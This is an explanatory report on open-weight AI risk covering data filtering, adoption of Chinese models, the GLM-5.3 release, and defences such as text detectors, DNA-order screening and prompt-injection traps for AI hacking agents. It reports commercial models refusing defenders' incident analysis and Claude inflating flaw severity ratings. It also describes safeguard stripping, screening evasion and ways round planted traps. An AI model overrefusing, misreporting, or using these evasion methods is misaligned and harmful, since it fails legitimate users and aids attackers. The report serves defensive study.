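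The researchers began with a list of technical terms taken from 24,453 biology papers. A program searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two, about 92 percent of the total. The researchers could either discard the rest or use a small classifier to pick out the documents that were really about dangerous biology. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. The researchers then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the unfiltered text.

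The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 percent on the original test, so they removed questions that a model could guess from the answers alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not fall.

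The more important result for open weights is that the missing knowledge was hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of relevant biology, and the models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps. Earlier defences, which developers add after training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text also quickly weakened those defences, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This matters for a successor because many legitimate users adapt a model to their own work and could otherwise remove its safeguards by accident.

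O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much, since the original training used about 1,800 times as many tokens. They expect that good data would be an attacker's main obstacle, because the research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies, as the researchers found when they gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer. This weakness may give an attacker little extra help, because a person who can find such a passage can read it without a model. None of the defences the researchers tried withstood a combination of attacks.

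It is uncertain how well the method would work for the most capable models. GLM-5.2 has more than 100 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and a model that reasons well might infer some of what the filter removed. Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer can't apply it to a model that is already public. The developer has to train a replacement, and people keep using the old model in the meantime.

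Filtering training data is harder for hacking than for biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Programmers learn to check the length of an input because an overlong one can let an attacker take control of the program. A model that learns this also learns what to look for in software that lacks the check. A developer could leave out network hacking tutorials, but a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs would still know much of what an attacker needs. Removing that knowledge too would make the model a worse programming assistant and give ordinary users a reason to stay with the old one, as many did with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

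### What draws companies to Chinese models

More recent evidence about ordinary users comes from a seven-month congressional inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House of Representatives' committees on China and homeland security published the results on 20 November 2026. They found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption, according to the House Select Committee on China's announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). In the full report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they add that American developers offer no open-weight model that can compete on both price and performance.

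*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a report that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token when companies pay for access over the internet. In August 2026, 60 percent of American token requests through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to compare models, so they may be more sensitive to price than other companies. But OpenRouter's records leave out everyone who runs a model on private machines.

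Airbnb is one such company. It runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered only "limited flexibility". DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months. Anysphere built a model for its programming tool Cursor on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees chose these three companies as examples of users of Chinese models, so their answers explain why such companies switched but don't show how common they are.

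A successor also has to compete with what people have built around the old model. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission on China, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face and described a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Even a cheaper and better American model would start without these derivatives.

Anysphere told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This suggests that companies will sometimes switch models for reasons other than price and quality. But SpaceX bought Cursor in August and develops its own Grok models, so it also has a commercial reason to stop using competitors' models.

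The committees' recommendations included a "national American open-weight initiative" that would combine public computing power, shared facilities for testing models and lawful access to leading American models for use in training. The committees were mainly worried about dependence on China, and an American model is not automatically harder to misuse. Attackers could download it as easily as GLM-5.2 and, if it were as good at finding software flaws, use it for the same purposes. The initiative would reduce that danger only if its developers also left dangerous knowledge out of the models or kept the most capable ones closed.

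### Defenders who needed a model that would not refuse

Legitimate users may also want fewer safeguards, as Hugging Face's security team did when commercial models refused to help it analyse the break-in of July 2026. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the intruders were OpenAI models taking part in a test, and identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not name the models that refused, but explains that their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

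The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to reconstruct the order of events and identify which passwords and keys the intruders had touched. The work took hours, and the team said it would usually take days. A month earlier, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws.

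The permissiveness that suited the defenders is also useful to attackers. NIST, the US standards agency, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop working attacks. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, the model refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

People drew different conclusions from the incident. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, said defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. The company's business depends on open models, but it was more cautious in its own disclosure.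 There it called the episode "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

A company that sells access to a closed model could win back some of these defenders by checking who they are and relaxing its safeguards for them, as Anthropic did for the partners who received Mythos 5. This would not meet Hugging Face's other need, which was to keep the attackers' data, and the passwords and keys in it, on its own machines. An open-weight successor could meet both needs, but its developer can't check who downloads it. If the successor analyses attack code well, attackers can use it too. If its developer has trained it to know little about attacks, defenders have a reason to keep the old model, and hubs and hosting companies have a legitimate reason to go on offering that model.

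Substitution is therefore more promising for some dangers than for others. Few legitimate users need a model that can produce sexual images of children or explain how to make a virus more infectious, so a successor without those abilities could satisfy nearly all of them. Substitution is less promising for hacking because defenders need much the same ability as attackers. A cheaper and better American model might persuade Airbnb to move its customer service away from Qwen, but it would not stop a criminal who already has GLM-5.2.

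## Experiments on defences against a particular model

A targeted countermeasure can work even if people keep using the old model, whereas a safer successor reduces harm only if they stop. For example, defenders can patch the software that a model could attack, as they began doing before the release of GLM-5.3 in 2026. Researchers have also experimented with detectors for machine-written text, better screening of DNA orders, traps for AI agents that break into networks, and tiny changes to pictures that stop a model from imitating an artist's style.

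Defenders can study an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one. They can download the same weights that attackers use, run the model as often as they like and test defences against it, and the developer cannot change it in the meantime. But attackers can modify their copies, and nobody can make them install an update that would make the model easier to detect or resist. Attackers can also study any public defence just as thoroughly.

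### Detectors for machine-written text

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built Grover, a language model that writes a news article to fit any headline (*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, 2019). One aim was to learn how to recognise such articles. They trained detectors on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, then tested whether the detectors could tell new ones apart. Guessing would be right half the time. The best detector built from another language model was right 73 percent of the time, while one built from Grover itself was right 92 percent of the time.

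Grover was good at detecting its own articles because of how it chose words. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software usually discards the least likely words because they tend to produce nonsense. People sometimes use these unlikely words. Suppose 96 percent of the words people write fall within the range the software allows. Only about one in 3,500 human-written articles of 200 words would then stay entirely within that range (0.96 to the power of 200), whereas every generated article would. A detector built from the same model can locate the cut-off most accurately.

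Zellers and colleagues concluded that developers should publish strong text generators, because defenders would otherwise have little protection against people who trained their own. But a detector's accuracy depended on its size relative to the generator's, falling below 81 percent when the generator was larger and rising above 98 percent when the detector was larger. Detectors trained with very few articles from the largest Grover model stayed near 50 percent accuracy, though adding articles from a smaller Grover model raised it to about 78 percent. Once a model's weights are public, defenders can generate as many examples as they need, but they can't do so for a derivative that an attacker keeps private.

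OpenAI's work on GPT-2 weakened the argument for publishing weights, because defenders needed samples of the model's writing but not necessarily its weights to build a detector. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that a detector built from RoBERTa, a different kind of language model, recognised text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95 percent accuracy. It did better than detectors of similar size built from GPT-2 itself. OpenAI had published samples from all four sizes of GPT-2 in May 2019, about six months before it released the largest. A developer can likewise publish samples before weights to give people who build detectors a head start.

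The OpenAI detector's accuracy depended on settings that anyone running the model can change. A version trained on text from one method of choosing words was about 99 percent accurate on similar text but close to 50 percent accurate on text from another method. OpenAI largely fixed this by training the detector on text from the method that was hardest to detect. This version was at least 94 percent accurate across all the methods and model sizes tested.

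It is harder to prepare for every way an attacker might retrain a model. OpenAI tried a simpler method, in which the original GPT-2 judged whether a text was machine-written, and found it 83 to 85 percent accurate. Accuracy dropped to 76 percent when the generator was trained further on Amazon reviews, which changed how it wrote. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 on extremist texts, and Grover's detector then missed nearly all the output. Attackers can also edit the text afterwards. *Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) describes weaknesses in the detector that were exposed by small changes to news articles.

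Even 95 percent accuracy is too low for deleting individual posts. Suppose 1 percent of a million posts on a forum are machine-written, and a detector classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It will catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 others, so more than four in five of the flagged posts will have been written by people.

A weak detector can be more useful for judging a whole network of accounts than a single post. Grover's detector rarely mistook human writing for a machine's, so the Middlebury researchers argued that a network would be suspicious if even one or two percent of its posts were flagged as fake. If the detector flags 2 percent of machine-written posts and 0.1 percent of human ones, 1,000 posts from a machine-run network would produce about 20 flags, while 1,000 posts by ordinary users would produce about one. An investigator could use that difference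 to tell the two groups apart.

All of these figures are for models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, about one five-hundredth the size of GLM-5.2. OpenAI's results suggested that text from larger models would be harder to detect, and Solaiman and colleagues expected that examining the text alone would eventually stop working. They recommended that platforms also look at how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address. Spammers cannot change these signs by retraining the model, although they can slow down or rent more addresses.

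### Screening DNA orders

A model can design a dangerous protein on a computer, but someone still has to make the DNA that encodes it. Laboratories often order DNA from specialised companies, whose software compares each order with known toxins and pathogens. The companies can refuse an order no matter which model designed the protein. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, call DNA synthesis a "choke point" for this reason.

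In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, suspected that people could use open-source protein-design tools to disguise a toxin from the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann designed variants of the poison ricin on a computer and confidentially asked two suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to check them. The variants got through the existing filters.

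The full study covered about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening software flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. The headline of eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* gives the worst result, not the average. The preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that after the software's makers patched it, it detected an average of 97 percent of the variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to work.

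Before publishing, the team had to decide whom to tell. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, a company that makes screening software, argued that people who could repeat the experiment within a few hours already knew enough to be included, and that there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them". This resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's idea of counterfactual possession, since telling such people adds little to what they could find out alone. Microsoft's security staff helped plan the response, which followed the procedures emergency teams use for newly discovered software flaws.

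The joint work on the patch took ten months, according to Healthcare Digital's *Microsoft*. Horvitz and Wittmann had written their first technical report in October 2023, and the *Science* paper appeared almost two years later. Software companies usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before it is disclosed. Until the paper appeared, anyone could download the design tools, so secrecy protected the suppliers only as long as nobody else had the same idea. But a much earlier announcement would have told attackers about a weakness that the suppliers could not yet fix.

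The team's caution made the study hard to publish. The Tech (2025) reports that *Science* rejected the first version because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz then funded a non-profit organisation to decide how much detail each applicant could see, a system *Science* had never used. Hugging Face had given up on gating GPT-4chan, but far fewer people need the details of a screening weakness, so a small organisation can check each of them. The public can learn that the weakness existed and that suppliers have patched it, but does not get the data most useful to an attacker.

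### How well the patch should hold

The *Science* study made no proteins, so it did not test whether the redesigned toxins would be toxic. *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies* examined this question in a laboratory with harmless proteins. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) write in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that the results suggest the design tools tested may not be good enough to make a protein that still works and also evades the patched software.

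Wittmann and colleagues tested whether the patched software could recognise a disguised protein when a customer ordered its DNA in pieces. They divided 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 fragments and ran them through four screening tools. Two tools performed well without further changes. A third missed too many dangerous fragments, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Updated versions of both did better. False alarms matter because a supplier's staff have to review each flagged order, and they may be tempted to review less carefully if there are too many.

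Unless attackers obtain a supplier's screening software, they can't test it as privately as a spammer can test a published text detector, because each order shows the supplier what the customer wants. If the patched software catches 97 percent of variants and each order is independent, the chance that it misses three orders in a row is about one in 37,000. Orders from one customer would probably resemble one another, which would raise that chance, but even one flagged order can lead the supplier to investigate the customer.

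It is unclear how many attacks the patch has prevented. James Diggans, who is responsible for biosecurity policy at Twist Bioscience, said that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins. Such orders are too rare for anyone to compare their number before and after the patch.

The choke point also has gaps. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* says screening makes known pathogens harder to buy unnoticed from participating suppliers, but that does not cover companies that do not screen. A laboratory with its own DNA-making machine does not need a supplier. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), a 2023 US executive order encouraged makers of these machines to check their customers, which would create a second choke point.

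Screening will also become less reliable as design tools improve. The patched software still looks for resemblance to known sequences, and Wittmann and colleagues expect it to fail if future tools can design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, however, suggests that screening may keep dangerous pathogens out of most people's reach for many years while gradually becoming less effective.

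A longer-lasting defence would predict what a protein does instead of checking what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because only a small part of all possible sequences can produce a working protein, and proposes starting with toxins. According to Wittmann and colleagues, no such system was ready for use by July 2026. They doubt that a short piece of DNA is enough to show its purpose, so suppliers will probably also have to consider who is ordering it and what else that customer has bought.

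### Traps for AI intruders

An attacker can reach a network over the internet without going through a supplier, but the network's owner controls what an intruder sees there. An AI agent attacking the network uses the reply to each command to choose the next one. These replies come from the defender's machines, so the defender can include text meant to mislead the agent.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) describes Mantis, a system that defends against AI intruders with prompt injection, which is text that a language model treats as an instruction even though it arrived as data. Criminals use prompt injection against other people's AI assistants, for example by hiding an instruction in an e-mail. Mantis places instructions, adapted to the situation, in the data that the attacked machine sends back to the intruder.

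Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, developed a wider set of defences with the same aim. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues exploit several weaknesses of language models, including biases, limited memory and problems with the way they divide text into tokens. The title refers to three types of defence:

- A cloak hides valuable parts of the network by sending the agent in the wrong direction.
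- A honeytoken is bait, such as a false password, that no legitimate user has any reason to touch. Bait designed for language models can also reveal that the intruder is an AI agent.
- A trap keeps the agent busy, for instance by leading it into a loop.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* lists 11 practice machines on which they tested the defences from start to finish. These machines were built for hacking exercises and are simpler than a hospital's network, where an intruder could have many more ways around a trap. Employees and software on a real network might also set off the bait by mistake.

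When the attacker uses an open-weight model, defenders can try each trap on the exact model beforehand. Some traps should also work on its derivatives. For example, a trap that exploits how the model divides text into tokens should still work, because people who modify a model usually keep this part unchanged to avoid much more retraining. A derivative that never refuses may be easier to mislead, if removing its refusals also made it more willing to follow any instruction it reads. The experiments did not establish this, but a defender could check it by downloading and testing a few popular derivatives.

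*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* acknowledges that the success of Mantis depends largely on whether attackers can modify their model to ignore planted instructions. Prompt injection remains one of the hardest problems in language model security, so attackers have no ready solution. But developers of AI assistants are working hard on one to protect their customers from malicious e-mails and websites, and if they succeed, attackers will be able to use it too. An attacker who knows about a particular trap may need only a small program that removes the planted text before the model reads it, with no change to the model itself.

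Traps could still help by making attackers supervise their agents. Suppose a criminal's agents attack 1,000 networks a day unsupervised. If a person had to spend ten minutes checking each attack for traps, the checking would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight hours each. An attacker targeting only one bank would spend just ten extra minutes. Traps are therefore better suited to protecting many ordinary organisations from automated attacks than to protecting one organisation from a patient intruder.

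Planted instructions can also mislead the defender's own AI tools. If Hugging Face's machines had sent false instructions to the intruder of July 2026, those instructions might also have appeared in the records that its security team analysed with GLM-5.2, and the model might have followed them. A team that uses traps should therefore mark the planted text so that its own tools can remove it. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also include counterattacks among their methods, but these could harm a third party, because intruders often work from a hijacked computer.

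### Protecting pictures from imitation

Artists who put their work online have less control than the owner of a network, because they can't control what happens to a picture after someone downloads it. Two free tools, Glaze and NightShade, try to protect pictures with changes that people can hardly see but that disrupt an image generator's training. According to the University of Cambridge (2025), Glaze makes it harder for a model to learn an artist's style, while NightShade makes the model associate the style with unrelated concepts. Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025) reports that people had downloaded the two tools more than 8.8 million times. They are particularly popular with digital artists who want to stop models such as Stable Diffusion from imitating their work.

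In 2025 Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, presented a way to defeat these protections. It has three stages, as described by the University of Cambridge:

1. The program examines a picture to determine whether someone has protected it with a known tool.
2. It works out what the protection looks like, using publicly available examples of protected pictures.
3. It removes the protection, so the picture is again useful for training.

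LightShed recognised pictures protected by NightShade with 99.98 percent accuracy, and it can also remove the protection. The removal is what hurts artists, because a company that could only recognise protected pictures might leave them out of its training data, as many artists want. The researchers concluded that the tools offer "only a false sense of protection" (TU Darmstadt, *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25*, 2025). They share LightShed's code only on request and for research, but others can develop something similar now that they know it is possible.

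Preventing the second stage would have required keeping NightShade private. Anyone with the tool can protect a thousand pictures and compare them with the originals, so making it available to more artists also makes it easier to study. DNA suppliers, by contrast, can use a screening method without giving it to their customers.

An artist whose protected pictures have been copied is in the same position as a developer who has published a model's weights. The artist cannot strengthen the protection on those copies, because it is part of the file. If Glaze's makers release a better version, the artist can apply it to new work and replace the pictures on their own website, but anyone who saved the earlier files still has them. A company can collect protected pictures now and wait for a program that removes the protection, and that program has to work only once.

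Replacing a picture on a website helps in some cases. Someone who uses LAION-5B's links after the replacement will download the better-protected version from the same address. But a company that has both versions could compare them to learn how the new protection works.

Protection could also fail against a different model. Makers of protection tools can test them against a published model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, but someone who wants to copy an artist's style can use another image generator, perhaps one that did not exist when the artist published the picture.

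### What the defender controls

| Defence | What the defender controls | What it takes to improve the defence | Can attackers practise against it unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | A step that many designs must pass through | Each supplier updates its software | Not through a supplier, because each order is visible |
| Traps for AI agents | The machines under attack | The owner changes the planted text | Yes, if they know the trap and can build a copy |
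| Text detectors | The platform where the text appears | The platform retrains the detector | Yes, if the detector is public |
| Image protection | The picture, until someone copies it | The artist has to reach every copy | Yes |

Screening had the most promising results of the four, partly because a few suppliers could protect everyone who might be harmed by a protein made from the DNA they supply. A network owner's traps protect only that network, and a forum's detector only that forum. But relying on a few suppliers also means that one careless supplier can weaken the protection for everyone, just as a single hosting company can undo other companies' refusals to host the model.

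Text platforms can update a detector at any time and apply it to old posts as well as new ones, which an artist cannot do with a published picture. But they cannot undo a false story's effect on people who have already read it, and a text that one platform blocks may appear on another.

OpenAI released its GPT-2 detector to help other researchers but acknowledged that attackers could use it to get better at avoiding detection. A forum can reduce this risk by keeping its own retrained version private. Artists don't have that option, because every protected picture they publish gives opponents another example to study.

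The type of danger largely determines which defence is possible. Someone who wants to make a dangerous protein needs physical material, so suppliers have a chance to intervene. Hacking requires no such material, so defenders have to protect each network. A woman whose photograph is already online has the least control, because someone can save a copy and use an unrestricted image model on a private computer to make a fake. A platform can refuse to publish the fake, but only if someone tries to post it there.

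## The GLM-5.3 release of 2026, from early patching to public warnings

On 28 August 2026 Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that can find software flaws and write programs to exploit them. Some defenders had been preparing for such a model since April. In September a US government agency and Anthropic each warned the public about GLM-5.3. Few other releases allow a comparison of what people did before and after the weights were public.

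### Early access for defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic's later warning, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build a sophisticated attack from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected many other models to catch up. It gave early access through Project Glasswing to about 50 partners that build or maintain widely used software.

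Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, gives the first results. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an older Anthropic model had helped it find in an earlier version.

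Anthropic withheld most details of the flaws because attackers could use them until people had installed the patches, so outsiders could not check the company's claims. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier objected that the company was asking for trust and that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He also disputed that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

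### Finding flaws was faster than fixing them

The May report does not state how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. Anthropic published more about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,094 of those, or 62 percent, were high or critical.

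By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, and 75 of them (14 percent) had been patched. The company noted that most of the usual 90-day deadline still lay ahead and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But it acknowledged that maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overloaded, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code patched more flaws. Customers of another Anthropic tool, which used a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 in three weeks.

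Later counts of fixed flaws were also low. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that 97 of 1,596 reported flaws had been fixed as of June. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of flaws. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings and had reported about a tenth of them to maintainers. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, but Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as patched, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures.

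Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check his figures against the ledger. He also found that Claude had exaggerated the danger. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings. So some of the unfixed flaws matter less than the totals suggest. Even so, between 202 and 421 repairs is few for five months of searching, at least for open-source software. The partners could have made far more repairs of their own. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a gradual shift in its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them and getting the repaired software to users.

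### How long the head start was likely to last

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the two kinds of test behind this estimate. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, ranging from tasks suited to a technically minded novice to tasks that need an expert. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

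The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole network. The main one had 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treated this result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations, which also lacked defenders who might notice and respond to the attack. The combined estimate of the lag was shorter than the six to ten months that AISI had measured through most of 2025.

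With a lag of four to seven months from 7 April, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between early August and early November. GLM-5.3 arrived near the start of that period. AISI had warned against relying on such a forecast because its results did not show whether open-weight models would repeat closed models' unusually large jump in April. A defender who first learned of the estimate in July had only weeks left if the four-month lag was right.

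In late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had already issued a broader warning, urging organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such abilities away from criminals. He argued that governments should put less effort into restricting models and more into securing their own and companies' systems.

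The Five Eyes call came about nine weeks before the weights of GLM-5.3 became public, so criminals who read it could not yet download the model. Organisations had time to speed up their updates, but it is unknown how many did.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

When the Five Eyes agencies issued their call, the best open-weight models were still much worse than Mythos Preview at building attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured this ability with ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, reports that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Mythos Preview 57.2 percent. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later scored 32 percent, according to NIST.

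On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and reported a score of 54.4 percent. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that customers could also use it from the first day through Z.ai's coding products and paid online service. Z.ai could still block any customer who misused it.

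Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training the base model of GLM-5.2, partly on hacking exercises, and the new abilities came from that training. Anyone with the published weights of GLM-5.2 and enough computing power could attempt something similar. Testing a model at release can therefore miss abilities that further training might add.

Z.ai defended the release by arguing that defenders need an "open shield". It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers and claimed that its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. Axios describes over 1,000 of them as critical or high severity, while My Big Plunge describes 1,097 as medium to high. Only 53 of the flaws were public at the time of the announcement, because Z.ai was still notifying the affected projects. Its scanning probably added to the maintainers' backlog that had slowed Project Glasswing.

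The weights appeared on 28 August, a day after those of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, judged that outsiders could not tell what the delay had achieved. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that stronger safeguards were unlikely to last and that several developers released modified versions within days. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the published model. Any flaws its partners helped repair during the two weeks, however, would stay repaired.

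Z.ai also added a condition to the licence of the larger model. A company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $10 billion, counting its affiliates, must pass a safety review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. The condition could make the largest hosting companies more careful, but it exempts small hosts, including any that specialise in unrestricted derivatives. Flash has the ordinary MIT licence.

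### How many systems were still exposed

The 143 days from 7 April to 28 August are the head start in the exposure formula from the section on theory. With the earlier assumptions of 45 days to prepare the fixes and a halving time of 30 days, 98 days remain for installation:

2^(−(143 − 45)/30) ≈ 0.10

About 10 percent of systems would still have been exposed when the weights came out. If Z.ai had published them on 14 August, the share would have been 14 percent, so under these assumptions the two-week delay protected about 4 percent of systems.

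Anthropic's progress report dates from the 45th day, when only 14 percent of the serious open-source flaws that the company had reported had a patch. The formula assumes that every fix is ready by that day. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Share of systems exposed on 28 August |
|---|---|
| Fixes ready after 45 days, exposure halves every 30 days | 10% |
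| The same, but one system in ten never installs updates | 19% |
| Exposure halves every 44 days | 21% |
| Fixes ready after 14 days | 5% |
| Fix published on 28 July | 49% |
| No fix yet | 100% |

The 44 days correspond to Edgescan's average repair time of 63 days. The 14 days come from Anthropic, which reported that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out bugs that were still unpatched, and it may not include the time Anthropic needed to check and report each bug.

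The formula describes one flaw at a time. Across many flaws, the share that have a fix matters more than how quickly fixes are installed. The September ledger lists 2,298 flaws that Anthropic had reported and had not withdrawn or marked as duplicates. Of these, 202, or about 9 percent, had a fix. If 10 percent of systems were still exposed to each fixed flaw and every system to each unfixed one, the average exposure would be 92 percent. With the dashboard's figure of 421 fixes, it would be 84 percent. Installing updates twice as fast would barely change either result, but more help for maintainers could lower both considerably.

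An unfixed flaw is dangerous only if an attacker also finds it, and nobody has established how often that happens. Garrity identified 18 flaws in the ledger that already had a patch before Anthropic reported them, so other people do find some of the same flaws. Anthropic and Z.ai, which searched open-source projects with models of similar strength, could produce a better estimate by comparing the flaws they found in projects that both had searched. A large overlap would mean that an attacker with GLM-5.3 could probably rediscover many of the unfixed flaws. A small overlap would mean that these flaws are safer for now, but also that each search misses most of the flaws in those projects.

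### The September warnings

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available. The two warnings based on tests of GLM-5.3 came after its release. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the weights appeared, and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. It estimated from a combination of tests that the model was about four months behind the leading American models, some of which were available only to vetted users.

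CAISI's usual testing method may explain why it could not warn people sooner. To assess GLM-5.2, it downloaded the published weights and ran them on its own machines, finishing 22 days after their release. A government laboratory that waits for the weights cannot warn people about a model's dangers before the weights are public. CAISI could have tested GLM-5.3 during the two-week delay if Z.ai had included it among the partners, or if it had been willing to use Z.ai's online service.

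Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's warning on 29 September, after 32 days. In their ExploitBench test, the model receives a version of the browser with a known flaw and the patch that fixes it, and must build a working attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Attackers can also examine a published patch, so the result mainly indicates a risk to people who have not yet installed an available update.

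In another experiment, a researcher gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and eight hours of computing, which would cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. At that speed, an organisation that takes a month to install a browser update would be exposed for most of that month.

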